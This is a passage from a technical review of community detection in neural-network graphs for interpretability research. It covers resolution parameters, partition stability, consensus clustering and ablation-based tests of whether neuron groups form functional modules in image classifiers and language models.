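The usual remedy is to multiply the chance term by a resolution parameter, γ, where γ = 1 gives ordinary modularity. Merging two communities then raises the score only if *w* is greater than γ*K*₁*K*₂/2*m*. A γ of 1.5 separates the cliques in the ring, and 1.6 separates the two groups of 60 neurons.

However, raising γ also splits large groups. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) describes a graph with two 13-node cliques and a larger group whose internal edges are random. The larger group contains no communities, so a good method should keep it whole. But a random group can always be divided so that fewer edges cross the split than chance predicts, and with a high enough γ, that split increases modularity. If the random group has a mean degree of 100 and more than about 230 nodes, no value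 of γ both separates the cliques and keeps the group whole.

This conflict does not depend on the size of the rest of the graph. If the graph had 10 million edges, separating the two cliques would require a γ of about 800, which is enough to split the random group.

Lancichinetti and Fortunato tested the method on artificial graphs of 10,000 nodes, with communities of between 10 and 1,000 nodes. At every γ, it misplaced at least 10% of the nodes by merging or splitting communities, even when only a tenth of each node's edges left its community. Infomap, which looks for groups where a random walker tends to stay, found the correct communities in the same kind of graph. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues write in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach* that no known principle determines the right γ in advance.

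### The Constant Potts Model

Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, propose replacing modularity's random graph with a constant. Their Constant Potts Model (CPM) is equivalent to maximizing

Σ [*w*_c − γ*n*_c(*n*_c − 1)/2]

where the sum runs over all communities, *w*_c is the weight inside community *c*, and *n*_c is its number of nodes. Every pair of nodes inside a community costs γ, whatever the nodes' degrees. Merging two communities raises the score if the weight between them is greater than γ*n*₁*n*₂.

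In an unweighted graph, γ is therefore a density, the share of possible edges that are present. In the best partition, the density is at most γ between any two communities and at least γ between the two parts of any community that is split. Two neighbouring cliques in the ring have one of 25 possible edges between them, a density of 0.04, so any γ between 0.04 and 1 separates the cliques, however long the ring is.

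Traag and colleagues call a method resolution-limit-free if any set of communities from its best partition is still the best partition of those nodes after the rest of the graph is removed. The CPM meets this definition, but it still merges the cliques if γ is too low. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) argues that the definition does not fully address the problem Fortunato and Barthélemy raised.

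The researcher still has to choose γ, and a single value may not suit the whole graph. Suppose a graph contains the five-node cliques and a random group of 1,000 nodes with a mean degree of 20. Separating the cliques requires a γ above 0.04, but the large group has a density of 0.02 and would be split at that value. Lancichinetti and Fortunato found that the CPM, like modularity with a resolution parameter, fails when communities differ greatly in size. Traag and colleagues calculated γ in their tests from the known densities of artificial communities, but a researcher studying a real network does not know those densities.

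With weighted edges, γ is measured in weight per pair of nodes, so unlike a density it can exceed 1. Merging two communities raises the score if the average weight between their members, counting missing edges as zero, is above γ. Shilov and colleagues used values of γ from 32 to 1,024. Their edge weights are z-scores that measure how much more often than expected two neurons are both among the most influential for a prompt, and edges below 8 were dropped. At γ = 32, two groups stay separate unless the average z-score between their members is above 32.

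A γ chosen for CPM on one graph cannot be reused on another without checking the scale of the weights. Z-scores grow roughly with the square root of the number of prompts, so ten times as many prompts would make them about three times as large, and the same γ would then give larger communities. In a weight graph, rescaling a neuron can also move its edges above or below γ. The γ in modularity has no units, so multiplying all weights by the same number does not change the communities it gives.

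In spectral clustering, the number of groups, *k*, plays a similar role, but it leaves their density open, whereas the CPM sets a density and not a number of groups. If the ring grows from 30 cliques to 300, *k* must rise from 30 to 300, and the minimum γ for modularity rises from 1.36 to 13.6. A CPM value of 0.5 works for both rings. The CPM value is therefore the easiest of the three to keep constant as a graph grows, provided that the density of the graph's communities stays the same.

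Researchers can use more than one value of γ. Shilov and colleagues pooled communities from six values, which raised the share of new prompts they could partly explain from 5.7% to 10.3%.

### Many partitions with nearly the best score

Even at a fixed resolution, many partitions may score almost as high as the best one. Good and colleagues consider a graph with *k* weakly connected groups of equal total degree. Merging two of them lowers *Q* by at most 2/*k*², which is 0.005 for 20 groups. If the 20 groups form a chain and each may merge with at most one neighbour, there are 10,946 possible partitions, and none scores more than 0.05 below the partition into 20 groups. The number of near-equal partitions grows exponentially with the number of groups, so the problem is worst in graphs that really are modular.

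These partitions can differ even in their largest communities. Good and colleagues sampled high-scoring partitions of the metabolic network of *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis. Almost half of the average difference between partitions came from the membership of the two largest communities. A researcher who described the network's main modules from one run might describe different ones after another.

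Repeating a fast algorithm can understate the problem. Good and colleagues compared Louvain with simulated annealing, a slower random search, on the same network and measured how much the average density of communities varied between partitions. The standard deviation was 0.095 for Louvain and 0.223 for simulated annealing. Deterministic methods need particular caution because they return the same partition every time, which hides the alternatives. Good and colleagues also expect the problem to be worse in most weighted graphs, and nearly all graphs of neural networks are weighted.

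### Measuring agreement

Several scores besides the adjusted Rand index measure how similar two partitions are. Variation of information is the number of bits needed to identify a random node's community in one partition given its community in the other, plus the number needed for the reverse. It is zero for identical partitions. Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how much information the two partitions share, on a scale from 0 to 1.

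These scores can rate the same pair of divisions differently. For the ring, comparing the 30 separate cliques with the 15 merged pairs gives an adjusted Rand index of 0.60, an NMI of 0.89 and a variation of information of 1 bit. NMI can also be high by chance when there are many small groups. Two unrelated random divisions of the ring's 150 nodes into 30 groups of five have an NMI of about 0.55, while their adjusted Rand index is about 0. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) finds that the biases in NMI can change which clustering algorithm looks best, and proposes a corrected version.

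A single score for the whole partition can hide one community that appears in every run. To find such a community, a researcher can match each community to the most similar one in another partition, using the Jaccard index of their node sets. This is often more useful in interpretability, where the aim may be to study one community rather than the whole partition.

What a comparison shows depends on what changed between the runs:

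| What changes | What stays fixed | What disagreement indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed of the algorithm | Graph | Several partitions score about equally well |
| Sample of prompts | Model | The edges depend on which prompts the researcher drew |
| Training run | Architecture and training data | The communities are particular to one trained network |

For the second comparison, a researcher can use the bootstrap, which means drawing a new sample of the same size from the original prompts, allowing repeats, then rebuilding the graph and clustering it again. The third is harder because neuron 17 in one network need not correspond to neuron 17 in another. The researcher must first match neurons, for example by the correlation of their activations on the same inputs, or compare properties that need no matching, such as community sizes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work in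 which networks trained on the same mathematical task all learned one general algorithm but represented it differently. Retrained models may therefore have similar modules made of different neurons.

Stability is evidence of real communities only if it is higher than in graphs from a suitable null model. Putting every node in one group is perfectly stable, and a meaningless cut by depth can recur in every run on a layered network.

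### Building a consensus partition

If the runs differ, a researcher can combine them instead of keeping the one with the highest score. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2012), in *Consensus clustering in complex networks*, describe the following method:

1. Run the clustering algorithm many times on the graph.
2. For each pair of nodes, calculate the share of runs that put them in the same community. These shares form the consensus matrix.
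3. Set all shares below a chosen threshold to zero.
4. Treat the matrix as a new weighted graph and cluster it the same number of times.
5. Stop if all the partitions are identical. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Combining runs this way can partly correct for the resolution limit. In the ring of 30 cliques, neighbouring cliques can be merged in pairs in two equally good ways. If each occurs in about half of the runs, two nodes in the same clique are always grouped together, while nodes in neighbouring cliques are grouped together about half the time. A threshold of 0.7 removes the links between cliques, and the next round finds all 30. The method works only because errors differ between runs, so it would not help with a deterministic algorithm.

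In tests on artificial graphs, about 50 runs were enough, but the best threshold depended on the algorithm. The consensus matrix can be too dense for large graphs. *Fast consensus clustering in complex networks* (Tandon, Albeshri and colleagues, 2019) calculates its entries only for the original edges and a similar number of other pairs, which makes the method practical for graphs with millions of nodes.

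A consensus partition can hide real disagreement between runs. If half of the runs support one division and half support another, the researcher should report both. The consensus matrix is often worth publishing too, since it shows which nodes change communities.

### Variation in the edges

Rerunning a clustering algorithm on a fixed graph tests only the last step of the analysis. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied the step before it, estimating how much each edge matters. They focused on circuit discovery, the search for a small set of edges that accounts for one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

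Patching edges one at a time measures their effects exactly. In GPT-2 small, an edge's effect measured this way varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With attribution patching, which uses derivatives to estimate the effects faster, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

Averaging over prompts reduces this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. The variation is still a problem if a cutoff makes the presence of an edge depend on small differences between averages.

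Méloux and colleagues then repeated circuit discovery on 100 bootstrap samples for each of three tasks and three models. On average, two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.56, so two circuits of 100 edges would share about 72. The index was 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts, though they did not try this on the verb task. The bootstrap circuits' output differed from the full model's on 44% of inputs, so part of the instability may come from circuits that reproduced the model poorly.

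Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on a task that involves completing a year with a later one, two defensible configurations gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges that had only three edges in common. Their Jaccard index was 0.086, which exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the index for circuits of these sizes could not have exceeded 0.36.

Other studies suggest the instability is not universal. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overlaps between 0.8 and 1.0 across three seeds and different discovery subsets. *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses a method designed for stability and reports an average overlap of 0.97 in image classifiers. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits changed with reasonable analytic choices but were more stable than random circuits of the same size, although it tested only one model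 on one task.

Some of the variation also reflects real differences between circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, so the mix of templates in a sample can change the result. It recommends searching for a circuit separately for each template.

Stability also depends on the choice of nodes. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) ran circuit discovery with five seeds on ESM-3, a language model for proteins. Of the 180 attention heads that appeared in any circuit, 149 (83%) appeared in at least four of the five, compared with 3,394 of 9,461 neurons (36%). A graph of neurons therefore probably needs more data than a graph of heads to give equally stable results.

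Communities may be more stable than individual edges, because each depends on many edges. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports a partly similar result. When it resampled the example prompts, the circuits' edges had a Jaccard index of 0.58 to 0.77, but directions averaged over the circuits' features had a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.97. Researchers who cluster attribution graphs still have to check whether their own communities are more stable than the edges.

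### A procedure

1. **Sweep.** Try values of γ or *k* over a wide range, for example doubling γ each time. Shilov and colleagues tried 14 values, from 0.25 to 2,048. Run the algorithm about 50 times at each value, with different seeds.
2. **Plot.** Show the number of communities, their sizes and the average agreement between runs at each value, with the same curves for null graphs. Ranges where the real graph is clearly more stable than the null graphs are the best candidates, and there may be several if small communities sit inside larger ones.
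3. **Compare runs.** Rebuild the graph from at least 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and match the communities between them. If possible, repeat the analysis on a retrained model. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum average Jaccard index of 0.8, but a fair threshold for communities may be different.
4. **Report the range.** For each community, give the values of γ at which it appears, the share of samples that contain it, and the nodes that come and go. Choose γ before running ablations, or choose it on separate prompts, so that the most flattering result does not decide the setting.

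## Testing whether a community does a distinct job

A community can survive a strict null model and reappear in every run without doing anything in particular, because those checks concern only the graph. To show that it is a functional module, a researcher needs evidence about what the network computes. Five kinds of test can provide it, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Test | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
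|---|---|---|
| Agreement with labels | Membership of the group is related to a known property of its parts | Whether the network uses the group |
| Shared activation | The parts respond to the same inputs | Whether they affect the output |
| Ablation, compared with random groups of the same size and layers | The output depends on these parts more than on most others | Whether they do one job or many |
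| Double dissociation | Two groups matter for different tasks | Which other parts each task needs |
| Sufficiency | The group can do a task with other parts switched off | Whether another group could do it too |

The order of the tests is rough, since a group may pass every other test but match no label because nobody has named what it does.

Double dissociation comes from research on brain injuries. Suppose ablating group A lowers a model's accuracy on arithmetic from 90% to 50% but leaves its spelling at 90%. Group A may do arithmetic, or arithmetic may be more fragile, so that any damage would harm it first. If ablating group B harms spelling but not arithmetic, fragility cannot explain both results.

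A sufficiency test keeps the group running and switches off the rest of the model. No group of neurons in a language model could produce text with everything else set to zero, so researchers usually leave some other parts running. The test becomes easier to pass as they leave more of the model running.

### Labels are not ground truth

The easiest test compares communities with labels that the nodes already have, such as the topic of the texts that activate a feature. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) argue in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* that such labels are not the correct answer for a clustering algorithm, although network scientists have often graded algorithms as if they were. Labels describe the nodes and need not match communities, which describe how the nodes connect.

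When the labels and the detected communities disagree, there are four possible explanations. The labels may have nothing to do with the network's structure, or they may reflect a different aspect of it than the communities do. The network may have no detectable communities, or the algorithm may have worked badly. Most researchers had considered only the last.

The karate club from the section on block models illustrates the problem. The usual labels are the factions that members joined after the split. The most probable division into two groups under the basic SBM separates leaders from followers, while the degree-corrected SBM gives a division closer to the factions and so is better by that standard. But if the only available labels had been the names of the club's four officers, the basic model might have looked better on the same network. One of the faction labels is also an accident of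 timing, since a member who supported the president joined the instructor's faction because he was two weeks from his black belt exam and would otherwise have had to start again as a novice.

Peel and colleagues also proved that edges alone cannot determine a network's true communities, because several different processes, each with its own true communities, could have produced the same network. In addition, they proved that all algorithms are equally accurate when averaged over all possible community detection problems. One algorithm can therefore be more accurate than another only for a particular class of networks, which is a reason to choose one whose assumptions fit neural networks.

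*Community detection in networks* (2014) compared the communities found by popular algorithms with labelled groups in a collection of real networks, and every algorithm matched them poorly. *A Path Already Walked* proposes rejecting a claim that a language model is modular if the communities found in it match independently labelled functions, such as copying or refusing, no better than chance. The argument of Peel and colleagues implies that this rule could reject real modules whose function nobody had thought to label.

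In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao found such a mismatch. Their nodes, which they call modules, are whole weight matrices in three variants of Llama 2. They pruned each model for each of 174 multiple-choice datasets and recorded how much of each matrix remained. They also had ChatGPT list the skills that each question requires. The edge between two matrices is strong if both keep many of their weights when the model is pruned for datasets that require the same skills, and the edge between two skills is strong if they rely on the same matrices. They then ran the Louvain algorithm on both graphs.

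The communities of skills barely matched categories from cognitive science, such as memory and language. The adjusted Rand index between the two groupings stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08 in all three models, however much the researchers pruned. The communities of matrices differed significantly in their skills, but this result is nearly circular because the edges were based on those skills.

In a more useful test, Bhandari and colleagues further trained only the matrices in the community associated with a dataset's skills. They compared this with training the same number of randomly chosen matrices, all the matrices, or none. Training the community changed the weights most, but it gave no clear gain in accuracy over training randomly chosen matrices. Training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy.

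This is weak evidence against treating the communities as functional modules. Further training shows where a model can learn, and a model may be able to improve a skill by changing parts that did not previously contribute to it. The nodes are also very coarse. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has only 224 such matrices, and each could contain parts of many functional modules.

### Groups that are active together

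Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond strongly to the same texts in three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They built a bipartite graph of neurons and texts, where an edge's weight is the neuron's average absolute activation on the text, after scaling each neuron to a common range. Their algorithm divides the neurons and texts together into *K* paired groups. It moves one neuron or text at a time to increase the product of the average activation within pairs and a score that penalizes very small groups.

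The method requires every neuron and every text to be in exactly one group, so the experiments do not show that the model's functions are "decoupled". The algorithm also beat *k*-means and four other clustering methods, but on a score that it maximizes and the others were not designed to.

A fairer comparison used a simple classifier to predict a text's category from the average activation of each group. In the largest model with 15 groups, the classifier was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 79.1% for *k*-means groups. Averages over random groups of neurons might also predict the category well, so this test needs random groups as a baseline.

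Yu and colleagues named the groups by having a language model summarise the texts that activated them. With ten groups, one was named "Algorithmic Programming", which split into more specialised groups when the number was raised to twenty, including one for analysing and debugging code. The groups therefore respond to recognisable topics, but a neuron can respond to program code without helping the model write any. Only an intervention can show whether it helps, and none of these tests changed a neuron's activation.

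### Damage compared with random groups

The 2021 study of image classifiers by Hod and colleagues is a careful version of the ablation test. They clustered graphs built from either absolute weights or squared rank correlations between activations, then split each cluster by layer. They ablated each resulting group and compared the damage with that from ablating 19 random counterparts.

They summarized the results with two numbers. The Fisher statistic is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is a group's scaled rank among its random counterparts. The most damaging groups have the lowest *p*. The statistic would be about 0.98 if clustering made no difference, and 3.69 if every group did more damage than all of its random counterparts. The effect measure is the average of 2*x*/(*x* + μ), where *x* is the damage from ablating a group and μ is the average damage from ablating its random counterparts.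 A value of 1 means that the groups and their counterparts do equal damage. The table gives the results for weight graphs of whole networks.

| Network | Fisher statistic | Effect measure |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 |
| Small CNN, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 |

All the Fisher statistics are above 0.98, but the typical group was more damaging than a random one in only two of the five networks. The effect measure corresponds to about 50% more damage than a random group causes in VGG-16, and about half as much damage as a random group causes in the VGG for CIFAR-10.

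Clustering can produce this mixed pattern even if the neurons in a group do not work together. Suppose a layer has 20 neurons. Ablating any one of the first ten lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point, and ablating the others has no effect. If the important neurons have larger weights, a clustering method may put them all in one group. Ablating that group lowers accuracy by 10 points, ablating the other group has no effect, and ablating ten random neurons lowers accuracy by about 5 points. The Fisher statistic is then 1.86 and the effect measure is 0.67, not far from the values for the VGG on CIFAR-10.

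A better control would use random groups whose neurons are individually as important as those in the community. Researchers could also check whether ablating the whole community does more damage than ablating its neurons one at a time does in total. The six Llama neurons in the introduction pass this second test, since ablating any one of them leaves most predictions nearly unchanged.

Hod and colleagues also tested coherence. If a group helps to recognize particular classes, ablating it should harm some classes much more than others. In every network, the difference between the most and least affected classes was smaller than for random groups, with effect measures between 0.41 and 0.98, so the groups were not specialized by class.

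Another test of coherence measured how strongly a generated image could activate a whole group. In the VGG for CIFAR-10, groups from the activation graph reached about twice the activation of random groups, which is unsurprising because the clustering had put neurons with correlated activations together. For groups from weight graphs, the test is more independent of the clustering, and the activation ranged from about 23% below that of random groups to about 22% above.

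These networks are tiny by 2026 standards. Later researchers mostly either trained networks to be modular, instead of looking for modules in ordinary ones, or moved on to language models.

### Two tasks, two groups

A year earlier, in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) first chose a task and then looked for the weights it needs. They froze a trained network's weights and gave each one a probability of being kept. They then trained these probabilities to preserve accuracy on the task, with a penalty for keeping weights. The result is a mask that keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero.

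In one experiment, networks received four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and had to give the last two digits of both *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*. The table shows the accuracy of a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, when different sets of its weights are kept. Guessing would give 1% accuracy.

| Weights kept | *a* + *b* | *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Only those for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% |
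| All except those for *a* + *b* | 2% | 100% |
| Only those for *c* + *d* | 1% | 100% |
| All except those for *c* + *d* | 99% | 2% |

This is an almost perfect double dissociation, and each set of weights is also sufficient for its own sum. The separation was less complete in a simple layered network. Removing the weights for *a* + *b* left that network with 20% accuracy on that sum and 94% on the other.

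Two different tasks can share more of a network's weights than two copies of the same task. When an extra input determined whether a network added or multiplied the same two numbers, the masks for the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Csordás and colleagues concluded that weight sharing depends mainly on whether tasks have the same inputs and outputs, and much less on how similar the tasks are.

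They also found separate weights for single classes in CIFAR-10 classifiers. Removing the weights that only one class needed greatly reduced accuracy on that class but had little effect on the others. Without the "airplane" weights, the network tended to classify airplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background. Hod and colleagues found almost no specialization by class, so the result may depend on whether researchers search for a class's weights directly or cluster the neurons first.

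Training a mask can create an ability as well as reveal one, because choosing which weights to remove is a form of learning. The tests that remove the weights the mask selected and keep the rest are therefore more convincing. Neither test uses a graph, so the results do not show whether a clustering method would have found the same weights.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* also starts with tasks, but uses six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Its 46 tasks cover four domains: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, the study used attribution patching to find the 0.1% of MLP neurons that mattered most. It then replaced their activations with values from a version of the problem that has a different answer, and tested the model on the other 45 tasks.

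| Domain of the ablated neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in that domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

These are double dissociations between domains, and they hold for tasks that were not used to choose the neurons. The comparison is stricter than one with random neurons because the groups are equal in size, lie mostly in the same middle and late layers (language neurons are also common in early layers), and each matter for some task. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else, so shared vocabulary within a domain is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

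The separation is incomplete. Ablating the top neurons for one social task lowers performance on the others by only 7.9%, so most of the ability must depend on other neurons or survive through backups. When the researchers clustered the tasks by shared neurons, the clusters closely matched the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. Their results are good evidence that large language models contain separable groups of neurons, but they did not cluster the neurons themselves, so the results don't show whether community detection can find those groups.

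### Groups that work alone

Golechha and colleagues tested the sufficiency of clusters in the networks they had trained with a penalty on weights between clusters. They trained their CIFAR-10 network for one pass through the training images, divided a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs into four clusters, and then trained for ten more passes with the penalty.

The team tested each of the four clusters by ablating it alone and by ablating the other three. With only one cluster active, the network could still recognize some of the ten classes well. These clusters therefore specialized by class, unlike most groups in the networks of Hod and colleagues. They were also more separate than those groups, but the team had trained them to be separate.

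The circuits also became smaller. For each class, the team pruned the network to find a small set of weights that could still recognize it. On CIFAR-10, these circuits had on average 61% more weights in the network trained without the penalty than in the clustered network. On handwritten digits, they had about 38% more. However, the penalty pushes roughly three quarters of the weights in the clustered layer towards zero, which might shrink the circuits even without clusters. A fair comparison would include a network with equally many small weights but no clusters.

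Golechha and colleagues report no loss of overall accuracy on either task, but they expect the trade-off to become harder with larger models and more difficult tasks. The effect on accuracy is uncertain even for their CIFAR-10 network. They report accuracy above 95% for every class, which would be extraordinary on new images for a network with one convolutional layer, so the figure probably refers to the training images. The eigenvalue penalty of Filan and colleagues, which separated groups much less, lowered accuracy on new images by about 4 percentage points.

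Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, carried out the most detailed interventions on groups from an activation graph among the studies in this section. They worked with Gemma 2 2B and a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features at each layer, and built a separate graph for each prompt in these steps:

1. At each token, keep the five most active features in each layer.
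2. Add an edge between features in adjacent layers if their activations have a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens.
3. Remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large collection of text.
4. Treat each remaining connected piece of the graph as a group.

For a prompt about the capital of China, one group represents China and another represents the idea of a capital city. Ablating the China group changed the most likely answer from Beijing to Madrid, followed by Warsaw and Rome. Ablating the capital group made "the", "China" and "Beijing" the most likely next words. The first ablation removed the country but kept the request for a capital, and the second mostly did the reverse, so this single prompt shows a small double dissociation.

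The researchers then ablated the groups tied to what the prompt asked about and amplified groups from another prompt. For example, they could make the model give Nigeria's main language when the prompt asked for China's. The table shows how often the model gave the answer they intended when they replaced the concept (such as the country), the relation (such as "capital city"), or both.

| Task | Concept | Relation | Both |
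|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

On facts about countries, using only the most influential feature from each group gave 83%, 83% and 75%, so the other features in the groups also matter. These experiments show that amplifying a group is often enough to supply a concept or relation, but not that the group can work alone, because the rest of the model keeps running. The researchers also tuned how strongly to amplify the features.

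To test how specific the groups are, Deng and colleagues ablated the groups for one item and tested the model on others. Ablating the groups for country facts left accuracy at 100% on other country facts and on verbs, and 93% on translation. The groups for verbs were much less specific, and ablating them reduced accuracy to 73% on country facts, 64% on translation and 63% on other verb questions.

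It is less clear how much the graph contributed. Suppose two rare features in adjacent layers are both active on the word "China" and nowhere else in the prompt. Their correlation is exactly 1, whether or not one affects the other. A group can therefore be just a list of rare features active on the same word, which a researcher could compile without a graph. The researchers also chose by hand which groups represented each concept or relation, based partly on what ablation did. For translation and verbs, they combined several groups. They did test steering with differently worded prompts, so the success rates do not depend only on the prompts that produced the groups. A useful baseline would be the same number of features chosen at random from those active on the same words.

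### Separate groups with the same job

Even a perfect clustering of the wiring may not match a network's functions, because a network can do the same job in two places. The recurrent network of Csordás and colleagues learned addition twice, in separate weights, although one adder could in principle have handled both pairs of numbers. The double dissociation therefore shows that the two sums use different weights, but not that they require different kinds of computation.

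In another experiment, the team trained a network on a series of tasks that differed only in how the pixels of handwritten digits were rearranged. The network could have undone each rearrangement in its first layer and reused the rest of its weights, but it mostly used new weights for each task until few free weights remained.

Copies that work on the same inputs can also make ablation tests misleading. Suppose two groups each compute the correct answer, and a later neuron takes the larger of their two outputs. Ablating either group alone leaves the output unchanged, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though ablating both destroys the answer. *A Path Already Walked* mentions the related Hydra effect, in which a language model partly recovers after an attention head is ablated. The paper suggests testing whether other parts take over the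 work and whether those parts form a densely connected core.

Researchers can look for such copies by ablating communities in pairs, but 100 communities form 4,950 pairs. Comparing an activation graph with a weight graph may narrow the search. Copies that process the same inputs are active together, so the activation graph will tend to put them in one community, while the weight graph may separate them if there are few connections between them.

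### Several jobs in the same neurons

The opposite problem occurs when one set of neurons does several jobs. Suppose a network has to copy two numbers, *x* and *y*, to two separate outputs. Its two hidden neurons, with the ReLU left out for simplicity, compute *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. The first output is half the sum of these values, which is *x*, and the second is half their difference, which is *y*.

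In the graph of absolute weights, each hidden neuron has equally strong edges to both inputs and both outputs, so there are no communities. Ablating the first neuron changes the outputs to (*x* − *y*)/2 and (*y* − *x*)/2, which damages both jobs equally. Both the wiring and the ablation suggest that the network does a single job, although it copies two unrelated numbers.

A researcher can separate the jobs by looking at directions instead of neurons. The number *x* moves both neurons up or down together, while *y* moves one up and the other down. Removing the direction for *x* sets the first output to 0 and leaves *y* intact. This example has as many neurons as jobs. With superposition there are more jobs than neurons, so some jobs have to share neurons and no partition of the neurons can separate them all.

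A graph of features can in principle solve this problem, but only if the sparse autoencoder finds the right directions. Deng and colleagues found that some of their features were still polysemantic. None of the feature descriptions in their groups for Spain mentioned Spain, and some features for the word "beautiful" were apparently about Scotland.

Two jobs can also use the same neuron but rely on different incoming and outgoing weights. Csordás and colleagues compare neurons to wires, which different computations can use at different times. Clustering the neurons would then hide the separation between the jobs' weights. One could instead treat each weight as a node, but this would make the graph far larger.

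### Wiring and activity in language models

In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin report structural–functional dissociation in two small Google models, Gemma 3 270M and 1B. Neuroscientists use this term when brain regions' activity is related in ways that their physical connections do not explain. Deng and Jin used transcoders to find 16,384 features in each MLP layer and built a separate co-activation graph for each layer from a million tokens of web text. They also report communities, hubs and short paths between features, with network measures similar to those of the cortex.

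Their abstract gives no null model, test or number for the dissociation. The claim also needs a definition of structure, because features in the same MLP layer have no direct connections. Structure could mean similar directions or similar links to other layers, and these definitions could give different answers. Earlier results on directions, from Li and colleagues' lobes and from conditional-dependence graphs, are mixed.

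*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares groups of model parts associated with capabilities ("parcels") with a structural graph in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It finds that parcels for more basic capabilities have higher degree in the graph, while parcels for more complex ones cover a wider range of meanings. This is a correlation between a parcel's position and its label, which is one of the weaker tests of whether a community does a distinct job.

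Low agreement between structural and functional communities is also hard to interpret without knowing how stable each partition is. Suppose the adjusted Rand index between them is 0.4. If functional communities from two different samples of text also agree at only 0.45, noise could explain most of the mismatch. If they agree at 0.95, the difference between wiring and activity is probably real. The researcher can then ablate communities from both graphs to see which set better predicts the damage. In the image classifiers of Hod and colleagues, neither graph was clearly better.

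## A complete analysis of neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B

Shilov and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire carried out every step of the analysis on one language model, from building a graph to ablating the communities in it. They started by looking for MLP neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions, not by choosing a task. They grouped these neurons before trying to find out what the groups do.

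### From prompts to neurons

The team ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, half from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical web text. They added about 470,000 prompts aimed at behaviours they expected to depend on few neurons, such as writing code or choosing a pronoun in German.

For each prompt, they scored every neuron at the last token only, where the model predicts what comes next. The score is the absolute value of the product of the neuron's activation and the derivative of the top prediction's log probability with respect to that activation. It estimates how much that log probability would change if the activation were set to zero. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.3 scores 0.6, so zeroing it should cut the prediction's probability to roughly 55% of its original value.

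They then kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, so every prompt contributes 150 neurons out of 430,080. They left out the last two layers because influence there is spread over too many neurons, even on a single prompt.

As a check, they tried to recover the neurons that earlier work had found for base-10 addition in layer 18. The 40 neurons with the highest average score included 17 of the 28 for ordinary sums and 14 of the 15 for sums with weekdays. The score is useful but misses some neurons known to matter.

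Keeping five neurons per layer is a strong assumption, because each layer contributes exactly five, whether it hardly affects the prediction or has 30 neurons that share a function.

### From neurons to edges

Two neurons get an edge if they appear together on unusually many of these lists. Raw counts would link the most common neurons to almost all the others, so Shilov and colleagues use a z-score, which measures how far the count exceeds the number expected from the two neurons' separate frequencies. They keep a pair if the neurons appear together at least five times and the z-score is at least 8.

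They describe the z-score in words and print no formula. The standard version assumes that each neuron's appearances fall on random prompts. If neurons *i* and *j* appear on *n*ᵢ and *n*ⱼ of *N* prompts, the expected number of joint appearances is *E* = *n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ/*N*. The actual number, *c*, then follows a hypergeometric distribution. Tumminello, Miccichè and colleagues (2010), in *Statistically validated networks in bipartite complex systems*, used this distribution to decide which genomes share more genes than chance predicts. When both neurons are rare, its standard deviation is close to √*E*, so

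*z* ≈ (*c* − *E*)/√*E*

For two neurons that each appear on 1% of ten million prompts, *E* is 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 31.6. They then need to appear together on at least 1,253 prompts to share an edge, a quarter more than expected.

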